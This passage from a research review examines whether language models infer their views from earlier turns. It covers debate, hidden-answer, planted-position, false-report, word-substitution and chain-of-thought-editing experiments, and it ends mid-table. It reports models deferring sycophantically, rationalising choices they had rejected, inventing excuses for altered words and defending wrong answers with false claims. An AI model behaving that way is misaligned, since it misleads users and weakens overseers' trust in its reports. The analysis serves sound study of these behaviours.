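The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Conservative texts raised Claude Sonnet 4's share of conservative answers by 4.5 percentage points, and progressive texts lowered it by 4.5. Since 18.4% of its answers changed in total, about 11.5% must have moved towards the text and about 7% away from it. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 points towards conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive ones, though it had less room to move in the progressive direction because only 21.6% of its initial answers were conservative. Reading shifted both models' answers towards the text, but by much less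 than the total share of answers that changed.

This net shift fits a general context effect, as the model had not argued for anything. But the prompt asked each model to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the text, so the model's own summary came between the text and the second set of questions. Deleting that summary before asking the second set would show whether it contributed to the shift.

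Geng and colleagues tested which parts of the texts changed the models' answers. For each of ten survey topics, they selected the sentences closest in meaning to the topic, varying the number from 10 to 200, and either blanked them out or gave the model only those sentences. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, 83% to 90% with the relevant sentences blanked out, and 77% to 90% after reading only those sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's broad framing drives the change more than specific information about the topic. But 50 relevant sentences alone changed as many of Grok 4's answers as the whole text did. Grok 4 may have responded to either the framing or the specific information, or it may have been unsettled on these topics to begin with. Testing it with a long text unrelated to politics, such as a cookery book, would help distinguish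 these possibilities.

### Whether actions changed too

For the survey topics, Geng and colleagues built small tasks in which the model used software tools. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint, where it could list and inspect applications and had to approve or deny each one. GPT-5-mini then judged which political position the actions reflected. In the published example, the model denied entry to an applicant whose documents were missing, and GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who favours open borders might also have denied that application if they held the job.

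The table gives another reason for caution. The research task put much less text into the context than the reading task, and every model's answers changed less after it. But in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, actions changed almost as often after the research task as after reading, and in Grok 4 they changed slightly more often. If the text were causing the changes in action, less text should usually have caused fewer changes. A simpler explanation is that these models often act differently when they repeat such a task.

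For the moral dilemmas, the researchers asked what the model would do in an official's place. In the published example about the street artists, the model proposed a trial with a noise limit, fixed hours and a plan for shutting down the performance. This is close to a compromise, but GPT-5-mini had to classify it as for or against. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed after 40.0% of debates, but its stated answers changed after only 24.9%. Geng and colleagues interpret such gaps as a partial mismatch between belief and behaviour, but forcing compromises into two categories could also produce them.

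### Writing and reading the same text

A debate judge reads the arguments but writes none of them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence, read a debate, and then chose again. Unlike people, the weaker models did not correct their judgments. They may have failed to follow the arguments, or they may have stuck to their first choice if it was still in the context. Asking for the second judgment in a new context that contained only the debate would distinguish these explanations. In some runs, the final question was about a related point that the debate had not covered, so a judge could not answer by repeating its earlier choice.

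None of these experiments compares writing an argument with reading the same one. As of December 2026, the only published comparison appears to be by Cummins and colleagues, who used GPT-4o's essays on Putin. Contextual self-inference predicts a larger shift after the model writes the essay itself, but their case relies only on a shift appearing in both conditions.

Testing that prediction requires the same essays in both conditions, because models argue better for some positions than others. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a model acting as judge rated arguments against the debaters' prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported than arguments in line with them. If one group of conversations contained the model's own essays and another group essays from elsewhere, a difference in quality could look like an effect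 of authorship. An experimenter could avoid this by taking the essays a model writes in one set of conversations and presenting them word for word as a stranger's work in another.

Even then, a model would keep only the text of its essay and perhaps its reasoning, whereas a person may also remember the effort of finding arguments. A larger shift after writing than after reading would therefore have to come from the label on the turn, the essay's position in the conversation, or reasoning the model could still read.

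## Experiments that hide an earlier answer or change its attributed author

When a model's stated view shifts after it writes an essay, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the essay's arguments, which might persuade any reader, or the labeling of the turn as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiments by using one-letter answers, which contain no arguments. They compared what models did when they could see their first answer, when they could not, and when the user told them that another model had given it.

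### Hiding the first answer

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2025. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave to the letters a and b. These probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers recalculated them with a temperature of 3.3, which made confidence roughly match accuracy on 40,000 other questions. Gemma answered about 76% of those questions correctly.

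The researchers then sent the question and answer back with a second message from the user. In half of the conditions, Gemma's turn still contained its answer. In the other half, the turn read "My answer is xx", and the user explained that xx had replaced the original. The user also passed on advice from an invented language model, whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or consisted of "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

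Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it. Most changes followed opposing advice. Without any advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one in roughly 12% of cases, an estimate based on the overall average.

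Some of that 12% is due to chance. But the software drew Gemma's answers from the raw probabilities, which give an option with a corrected confidence of 75% about a 97% chance of being drawn. Random draws alone would therefore rarely reverse an answer with even moderate confidence, so the new wording of the second message probably caused many of the changes.

Keeping an answer is not a mistake when nobody has offered new information, but Gemma was overconfident when it could see its earlier answer. Without advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. Seeing the letter b in its own turn gave Gemma no information about the city that it could not already work out.

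Hiding the answer had side effects in other models. GPT-4o took a harder version of the test, with the two latitudes closer together. When it could not see its first answer and received no advice, it changed its choice in 35.2% of cases, and its confidence in the original choice ended up 15 points too low. With the answer visible, it changed its choice in only 0.7% of cases, and its confidence was 14 points too high. About half of the confidence gap between the two conditions therefore came from GPT-4o losing confidence when its answer was hidden. A user who says that xx has replaced an answer may seem to imply that something was wrong with it.

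### Advice that disagrees

For each question, Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident an ideal reasoner would be in the first answer, given Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's final confidence was above or below that figure, on average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
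| Agrees with the first answer | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Suppose Gemma is 75% confident in b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. The ideal confidence in b is then

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.225}{0.400} \approx 0.56$$

so Gemma should keep b. When it could not see its first answer, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In this example, a reaction of that size would cut its confidence in b to about 27%, and it would switch to a. When Gemma could see its answer, it still reacted twice as strongly as it should have, but the boost from seeing the answer more than made up for the excess. The same example then gives a confidence of about 58%.

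Gemma's confidence was therefore closer to the ideal when the model could see its first answer, because two errors partly cancelled out. Opposing advice changed 39.2% of answers when the first answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. The higher rate is further from what the advice justified, although the lower one may look like stubbornness.

Gemma's overreaction was clearest when the adviser's accuracy was 50%. On a question with two options, such an adviser is no better than a coin toss, as the user pointed out, so Gemma should have ignored the advice. But when its own answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, that threshold rose to 92% and 96%.

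A letter credited to another model can therefore strongly influence Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. They also point out that an ordinarily sycophantic model would overweight agreement as well as disagreement, whereas Gemma gave agreeing advice only about 1.1 times the right weight.

Three other models also kept their earlier answers more often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden, but showing an answer did not always prevent them from changing it after opposing advice. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed after such advice.

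| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

OpenAI's o1-preview is a special case because it reasons before it answers, and OpenAI removed that reasoning before the next turn, so the model had some grounds for trusting its visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues could not check whether it trusted the answer too much, because OpenAI did not give access to the model's probabilities. They did not analyse a fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, further because it changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement.

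### Copying, invented cities and another author

Gemma might have copied the letter in its own earlier turn without considering the question again. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it could always answer, and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the forged answer in 74.5% of cases but changed a genuine one in only 8.8%. This rules out blind copying on easy questions. It is weaker evidence about the latitude questions, where Gemma was often unsure and had less reason to overrule the earlier letter. The 25.5% of cases where Gemma kept the forged answer are hard to interpret, because these results combine all kinds of advice and the adviser sometimes supported the wrong number.

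Gemma might also have favored text in its context over knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the evidence and the first answer were in the context. Gemma changed 33.2% of its first answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible, a gap of 16 points, compared with 19 in the original experiment. The two gaps are not significantly different according to the paper's main text, but the new one is significantly lower according to a caption in its supplement. Either way, most of the bias remained, and a stored belief about the cities cannot explain it because Gemma's weights contained nothing about them.

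The last control is the most relevant to self-inference. The user told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, whose accuracy was unknown, and that the advice came from yet another model. The bias then disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A general context effect does not predict this result. The published prompt changes only the user's second message, so the original answer apparently stayed in Gemma's turn. If so, the letter, its position and its role label were all unchanged, and what the user said about the letter removed its influence. The result also cannot come from the letter being unexpected for Gemma, because Gemma had produced it.

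But the new message changed more than the author. It described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to discount the answer. The original experiment gave no such warning about Gemma's own accuracy. The new message also invited Gemma to correct another model's answer instead of reconsidering its own. Stating the same accuracy for both authors would make the comparison fairer. Kumaran and colleagues report the changed-author control only for Gemma 3 12B, so it is unknown whether the bias in GPT-4o or o1-preview would also disappear.

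They conclude that visible answers serve as "proxies for the underlying evidence" that led to them. This idea is close to contextual self-inference and comes from a theory of human confidence in which people use their own choices to judge whether they are probably right. The researchers also cite a 2007 experiment in which people first decided which of two ways a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased towards the option people had just picked. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves people the effort of keeping every possibility in mind, but that explanation does not easily apply to a model that processes the whole question again on the next turn.

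Gemma gained confidence from its own answer but apparently ignored the other model's agreeing answer. A careful reasoner treating the answers as evidence would do roughly the opposite, because Gemma's own answer added nothing to what it already knew, while an agreeing answer from a similar model would be real evidence if that model had reached it independently. Gemma behaved much like people who defend their own statements but feel no loyalty to a stranger's, so imitation of human consistency explains the result at least as well as self-inference.

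### Probabilities and stated confidence

These conclusions depend on measuring confidence from probabilities. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compared that method with asking the model how confident it is. Four models that answer without separate reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, took multiple-choice tests and rated their confidence in each answer. Later, they saw their answers again and decided whether to give each one to a user or say "I don't know".

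The ratings predicted this later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The ratings scored between 0.51 and 0.68 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's stated confidence seems to partly reflect how willing it is to stand behind an answer.

That matters for anyone who repeats the 2025 experiment on a model whose probabilities researchers can't access, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model's stated confidence rose after it saw its own answer, it might be more committed to the answer without considering it any more likely to be true. Asking the question many times would avoid this problem but cost more.

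### A planted moral position

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) changed the attributed author of an earlier moral judgment, a kind of answer closer to the attitudes Bem had in mind. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas. In one, a hospital short of beds must decide whether to treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three first. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent).

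In the second of their three studies, Wang and Koch identified the answer to which each model gave the highest probability, then repeated the question with a different answer planted in the prompt. If the model's top answer was 5, the prompt might include the line "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions attributed the planted answer to the user or to another AI assistant. Wang and Koch counted the model as adopting the planted answer if it then gave that answer a higher probability than its original top answer. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

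| Model | Credited to the model itself | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 44.1 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 14.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Phi-4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Every model adopted the position more often when it was credited to that model than when it was credited to another AI. The difference was 74 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 5 for GPT-5.4. Sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, because no model adopted a position more often when it was credited to the user than when it was credited to the model.

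Wang and Koch describe the effect as much weaker in newer models, but their grouping does not quite follow release dates. Phi-4 (2024) is in the group with weak effects, while DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) is in the group with strong ones. The effect also persists in relative terms, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max were almost three times as likely to adopt a position credited to them as one credited to another AI.

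Part of the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 may come from which positions the researchers planted. Wang and Koch say they left out any position to which a model had initially given a probability below 0.01%. That left about 145 trials per version for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 had 468, the number produced by planting all six alternatives in all 78 dilemmas. The trials for GPT-5.4 therefore seem to have included positions to which it had initially given almost no probability, while those for GPT-4o included only positions to which it had given at least 0.01%. This difference cannot explain the whole contrast, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 424 trials and still adopted 80% of the positions credited to it.

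Bem expected people to infer their attitudes from their behaviour mainly when those attitudes were weak, and the results partly fit this. Wang and Koch could estimate how a model's confidence in its original answer affected its adoption of a planted one for seven models. In four of them, not including GPT-4o, greater confidence made the model significantly less likely to adopt the planted answer. But these estimates combine all versions of the planted line, including those that mention no previous answer, and most accounts of persuasion would predict the same effect.

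### The word "your"

The line "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3" could affect a model because "your" attributes the answer to it or because "Note that" draws attention to the answer. Wang and Koch tested each phrase without the other on 20 of the dilemmas and four of the models. Across the four models combined, removing "your" made them significantly less likely to adopt the position, while removing "Note that" made no clear difference.

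This is clearest in Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the planted position in 32.5% of cases with both phrases, 35.8% with "your" alone, and 10.0% when the line mentioned only "an earlier response". The wording made hardly any difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

GPT-4o appeared to need both phrases. It adopted the position in 80.6% of trials with both, 24.2% with "your" alone and 13.3% with "Note that" alone. But the 80.6% comes from only 31 trials, which Wang and Koch reused from the main experiment, while the version with neither phrase had 120. The smaller set presumably contained only positions that GPT-4o had found plausible, so the apparent need for both phrases may be an artefact.

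An earlier study, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found an effect from a similar change of wording. One model chose between two candidates, and another explained what the neutral characteristics of both candidates meant. GPT-4o then scored these explanations from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). When the prompt stated that a candidate "was chosen", explanations averaged 2.3 for that candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. When it stated that the candidate "was chosen by you", the averages were 3.5 and −2.3.

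The gap between the candidates grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points when the prompt said the choice had been made "by you", meaning the evaluating model, so about two thirds of the gap was present without those words. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether each gap was larger than zero but report no test of the increase, and the averages varied a good deal in the version without "by you".

### After a counterargument

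Wang and Koch also tested whether an adopted position would survive an argument for the model's original one. In GPT-4o, 26% of adopted positions survived, as did 27% in GPT-5.4, 28% in Qwen-3.7-Max, 47% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 86% in Qwen-2.5. Whom the planted line had first named as the author made no clear difference. In GPT-4o, about 24% of positions survived whether they were credited to the model, the user or another AI.

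Wang and Koch interpret this as commitment, in which a model defends a position because it adopted that position a round earlier. But the model had no record of doing so, because each counterargument came in a separate request that repeated the dilemma and the planted line and omitted the model's intervening answer. Wang and Koch looked only at cases in which the model had already adopted the position once, so the surviving positions may simply be ones it found fairly acceptable.

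The lack of an author effect at this stage is also ambiguous. According to the paper's description of the method, the second request repeated the same line as the first, but according to its list of prompts, this stage was identical no matter who had been credited before. If every second request contained "your previous answer", the three groups would probably give similar results even if the author mattered a great deal.

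### An answer in the transcript or a claim by the user

Gemma had actually given its first answer, which appeared in its own turn, whereas Wang and Koch's models had never given the planted answer, which appeared only in the user's claim. This difference affects how to interpret both the large and small effects.

A large effect may partly reflect deference, because a user who reminds a model of its previous answer may seem to want the same answer again. The models often changed their answers when the prompt gave any hint that the user wanted them to. In another part of the same study, the line asked models to consider position 3 and "evaluate it carefully", without suggesting that it was correct. GPT-5.4 then adopted the position in 84.8% of cases and Phi-4 in 96.6%. When the line called the position their own previous answer, they adopted it in only 12.4% and 17.6%. The newer models were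 therefore still easy to influence, but not by a claim about their earlier answers.

A small effect may mean that the model did not believe the user's claim about its previous answer. The conversation contains no earlier turn, so the model could reasonably ignore the claim. Wang and Koch connect the weaker effects with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy, which could have made newer models more sceptical of what users tell them. If so, GPT-5.4 might still favour an answer that did appear in its own turn. Nobody appears to have published Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on a model that recent, so the apparent decline since GPT-4o may be due more to reduced trust in users than to a change in how models treat their own answers.

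The user's statements about authorship also influenced Gemma. In the original experiment, the user told Gemma that it had written the answer above, and in the control, that it had not. Gemma may have relied on the user's statement both times, with no independent way to tell which answers were its own. An experimenter could separate the effect of the turn's label from that of the user's claim by leaving authorship out of the user's message and moving only the answer between turns.

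### Why an essay can work whoever wrote it

In Gemma, the effect of a first answer vanished when the user attributed that answer to another author. Cummins and colleagues found that an essay on Putin changed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. The two results are compatible. An essay's claims and examples remain in the context under any name, but an answer that is only a letter or a number on a scale conveys just what its author thinks, so its influence should depend far more on who the author is.

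The choice of the other author also matters. The essay experiments named the user as the other author, and in Wang and Koch's study GPT-4o adopted 44% of the positions credited to the user but only 17% of those credited to another AI. An essay credited to the user may therefore keep some influence that it would lose if it were credited to a stranger.

The effect can also be larger when the text is attributed to one author than to the other. In the choice between candidates, for example, the gap was wider when the prompt added "by you". The effect of GPT-4o's essays on its ratings of Putin could likewise include a smaller part that depends on the named author, in addition to a larger part that does not.

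Gemma's response to advice complicates this account, because a single letter from another model, given without reasons, changed most of its hidden answers. The adviser's letter and the original answer credited to another model differed mainly in how the user introduced them. The user presented the advice as information to use and gave its accuracy, but presented the original answer as the work of a model of unknown accuracy. If that description removed the bias, telling Gemma that the other model is right 75% of the time should restore some of it.

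## Experiments that alter what the model appears to have said

Wang and Koch told models that they had given a particular answer earlier, but the conversation contained no earlier answer to check. When the real answer is still in the transcript, the model can compare it with the user's claim. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this case by asking models to choose between two texts and then calmly telling them that they had chosen the one they had rejected.

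### A false report of the model's choice

Wu wanted to know whether language models could replace the people who compare chatbot replies to produce training data. The experiment covered fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and used 200 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which a person had marked the better reply. The model read both replies in a pair, chose one and gave its reasons. If it chose B, the user's next message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer stayed in the context. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model had objected to the false report or accepted it.

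Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

Wu's example of acceptance comes from a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 objected to 99 of 100 false reports. The model first chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said it had preferred A, it replied that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B "introduces an unnecessary and confusing tangent". People in choice-blindness experiments also give reasons for choosing faces they had turned down, but DeepSeek-V3 still had its own criticism of A in its context.

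Contextual self-inference does not predict this reversal. DeepSeek-V3 had chosen B in its earlier turn and given reasons, so if it had used that turn as evidence of its preference, it would have concluded that it preferred B. Instead, it followed the user's account of that turn.

Wu then repeated the experiment with a first turn that contained only the choice, without written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5% when the reasons were included. The increase was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%". One model showed the opposite pattern, and six rejected the false report almost every time with or without reasons.

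Wu concludes that some models detect the false report by shallow matching against their first answer, while others reread the two original replies. Neither explanation fits well. The bare letter B contradicts the user's claim as plainly as a paragraph does, so a model that matched text should still have caught the mismatch. Rereading the replies could show which is better, but not which one the model had chosen. A general context effect may explain the change more simply. A paragraph supporting B makes further praise of B more likely, and removing it leaves less context to counter the user's request for arguments for A. If so, the same paragraph should also make the model less likely to switch to A when the user attributes the choice to someone else.

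### Weak preferences and open pressure

Wu reports that models accepted the false report more often when their first preference was weak, as Bem's theory would suggest. But Wu counted a preference as weak whenever the model had picked the reply that the human labeller rejected, even though a model can disagree firmly with a labeller. The labels are also unreliable, since participants in Wu's human experiment agreed with them only 56.1% of the time.

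The two groups also differ in which reply the false report named. When the model picked the reply the labeller had rejected, the false report named the other one, which the labeller had preferred. If that reply was usually better, it was also easier to defend, and the model may have been correcting a poor choice. Counting how often the model picks the same reply in fresh contexts would measure the strength of its preference directly.

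In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median acceptance rate among thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B from this figure because a coding error had combined this pressure with a false report of their choice.

So models that reliably corrected the user about what they had chosen still gave up that choice when the user disagreed with it. Some switching is reasonable, because the quality of a chatbot's reply is partly a matter of taste, so the user's opinion is relevant. But the user gave no reasons, and a model that gives in nine times out of ten can hardly be giving its earlier judgment much weight.

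### Detection by rereading

A model can reject a false report without remembering that it made the choice. The letter B is in its first turn, so anyone who read the transcript could make the same correction. The nine models with very low acceptance rates evidently read the transcript accurately and were willing to contradict the user about a fact, but their corrections are not evidence that they had a separate record of the choice.

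Wu's human participants reported only 9% of swaps, but they had no transcript to consult. The page showed them the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. Their detection rate is therefore not comparable with the models'.

Rereading can also fail, even when the relevant text is still in the context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families on word pairs. In half the pairs, the user supplied both words and the model repeated the second. In the other half, the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately where the second word had come from, the models identified their own words every time, which the researchers attribute to retrieval from the context.

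In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified only 38% of their own words, compared with 76% of the user's. The average is 57%, and guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 70B did considerably better than the others. Since the models had repeated the user's words, both kinds of word appeared in their own turns. To tell them apart, the models had to check the transcript to see whether the user had written the word first.

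Models also differ in whether they can read the label on a turn. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Only seven recognised messages in their own role. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% when the text was in its own turn and at most 7% when it was elsewhere. Its answer depended on the label, not on whether it had written the text, so it would claim a planted message as its own.

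In that test, the message opened the conversation, which is an unusual place for a model's turn. When the message answered a user's request instead, five of 17 models recognised it.

For self-inference, a model must recognise a message as its own and then use that fact in a later answer. Li and colleagues tested something similar with a number-guessing game in which whoever had written a certain message held the secret number. The model should have told the user to go ahead and guess if the message was in its own turn, and made a guess itself if the message was in the user's turn. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B had both recognised their own messages, but their moves did not depend on who had written the message. Conversely, a label may affect a model's answers even though the model cannot report it.

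### Acceptance and deference to the user

A model that accepts a false report may have taken it as evidence of its own preference, or it may have gone along with the user. Wu's message also asked for arguments in favour of A, and models routinely argue for whichever side a user requests. The models also yielded readily to open disagreement, so deference could explain all the acceptance Wu found.

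Models often leave a user's false statements uncorrected even when they can identify them as false when asked, according to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). They object less when the user attributes the statement to a textbook than when the user attributes it to a friend. A model may likewise let a user's misreport of its own choice pass without believing it.

Polite wording makes acceptance harder to measure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users challenge their claims, 85% of replies validated the user and about a third apologised. But 59% of the apologetic replies still maintained the original claim, compared with 68% of the other replies. So a reply can open by agreeing with the user and then defend the model's first choice. In Wu's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the replies again and agreed with GPT-4o-mini in 95.8% of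 cases, so the scoring was fairly consistent. But this doesn't show whether a model that argued for A would choose A if the user had expressed no interest in it.

An experimenter could test for deference by comparing three messages that all ask about A's strengths. In the first, the user says that the model preferred A, in the second that a different model preferred it, and in the third that the user prefers it. If models chose A more often after the first message than after either of the others, attributing the preference to them would have had an effect beyond deference. Wang and Koch found a difference of this kind for moral dilemmas.

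Another solution is to leave out the user's claim and change the model's turn. In Armstrong's experiment, paired conversations differed only in whether a yes or a no was planted in the model's turn. The user never mentioned the planted word, so deference cannot explain why it affected later answers. But because the word was in the model's turn in both versions, the comparison doesn't separate self-inference from the general effect of text in the context.

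Planted turns do not always change the preference a model states afterward. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes returned to its usual preference after a planted turn, often without identifying the turn as not its own. The test used everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. A stored attitude could produce this result even if the model never noticed that the turn was planted.

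### Replacing words while the model writes

Cetoli's Sleight of Word benchmark changes a model's answer while the model is still producing it. Whenever the model writes "the", a program replaces it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model has to continue from there. The user doesn't mention the word, so the model has no claim from the user to defer to.

Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models on 100 simple factual questions, each combined with 100 names of everyday objects. Three of the models also classified every reply by majority vote. They counted a reply as derailed if it became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. They also recorded whether it gave the right answer, remarked that something was odd, or stated that a word had been substituted. A reply could meet several criteria. The table shows the percentages for six of the models.

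| Model | Derailed | Gave the right answer | Remarked on something odd | Said a word had been substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 | 48 | 46 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83 | 38 | 45 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 32 | 14 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 97 | 12 | 13 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66 | 47 | 9 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 62 | 48 | 1 | 0.0 |

Across the 19 models, 62% to 97% of replies derailed, and 1% to 46% remarked on something odd. No model mentioned a substitution in more than 1.3% of its replies, and the overall rate was below 0.1%. Cetoli also tried using as the replacement "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. This hint raised the share of replies that remarked on something odd from 16% to 22%, but it also raised derailment from 78% to 89%.

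When models did comment, they usually gave a false explanation. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" with "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" as its own mistake. Both replies resemble the process Bem described, because the model finds a word in its own turn and supplies a motive or excuse for it. But a person who found a stray word in their own message might write the same thing, so imitation explains these replies equally well. Qwen2.5-14B instead blamed "doormat" on a typo in the user's question, although the word had appeared only in its own answer.

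Correct explanations were rare partly because of the method. A sentence describing the swap will usually contain "the", which the program also replaces. Cetoli made an exception for "the" directly after a quotation mark, so that models could name the missing word, but the program still replaced it elsewhere in the sentence. One reply from Qwen2.5-32B reads "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The repeated swaps may also cause much of the derailment, since each one leaves the model with more broken text to continue. Replacing a single word once would make it easier to tell whether a model had noticed.

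Some of the few replies the judges counted as correct are also doubtful. In one, Qwen2.5-72B was listing the days of the week and proposed replacing "hammock" with "Sunday", as if correcting a typo. In another, Qwen2.5-14B described a substitution in the user's question. Neither model detected that someone had altered its own output, so even the tiny rates in the last column may be too high.

The models' probabilities changed whether or not they commented on the swap. Cetoli found that average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an undisturbed answer for all 19 models. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on something odd in only 13% of its replies. Cetoli interprets the rise as a sign that the models internally registered the swap. It could equally be that text is harder to predict after a word that makes no sense, no matter who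 wrote it.

### Noticing oddity or recognising authorship

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, compared a model's own text with another model's. They edited the written reasoning of four open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. They left half of the samples unedited, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When warned that changes were possible, the models did only modestly better than chance. In many cases they were not significantly better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, they performed at chance.

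The models were about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues also told the models that one step had changed and asked which it was. The models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%. An irrelevant step looks out of place to any careful reader, but a good paraphrase can be detected only by comparing it with what the model originally wrote. The models therefore seem to have detected steps that looked odd, rather than differences from their own words.

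There is some evidence that a model can use more than the transcript to judge whether it wrote something. Llama-3.1-70B can report, when asked, that someone else wrote the opening of its answer. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) could reverse this report by changing activations that appear to hold the topic the model had been about to choose. That topic never appeared in the transcript, so someone reading only the transcript could not compare it with the opening.

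## Persistence with earlier wrong answers

Models defend their own mistakes as well as words that an experimenter has planted, sometimes by making false claims. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT, both now long out of date, and found that the models could often recognise these claims as false in a fresh context.

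### An answer before the working

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. When a model gets one of these questions wrong, it tends to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as a factor, a senator or a flight. The researchers asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

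When asked whether 9791 is prime, GPT-4 said no, claiming that it equals 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. In new conversations, GPT-4 correctly said that neither 13 nor 751 divides 9791. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got wrong, and the percentage of those wrong answers for which the model later recognised that its supporting claim was false.

| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong | ChatGPT, recognised | GPT-4, wrong | GPT-4, recognised |
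|---|---|---|---|---|
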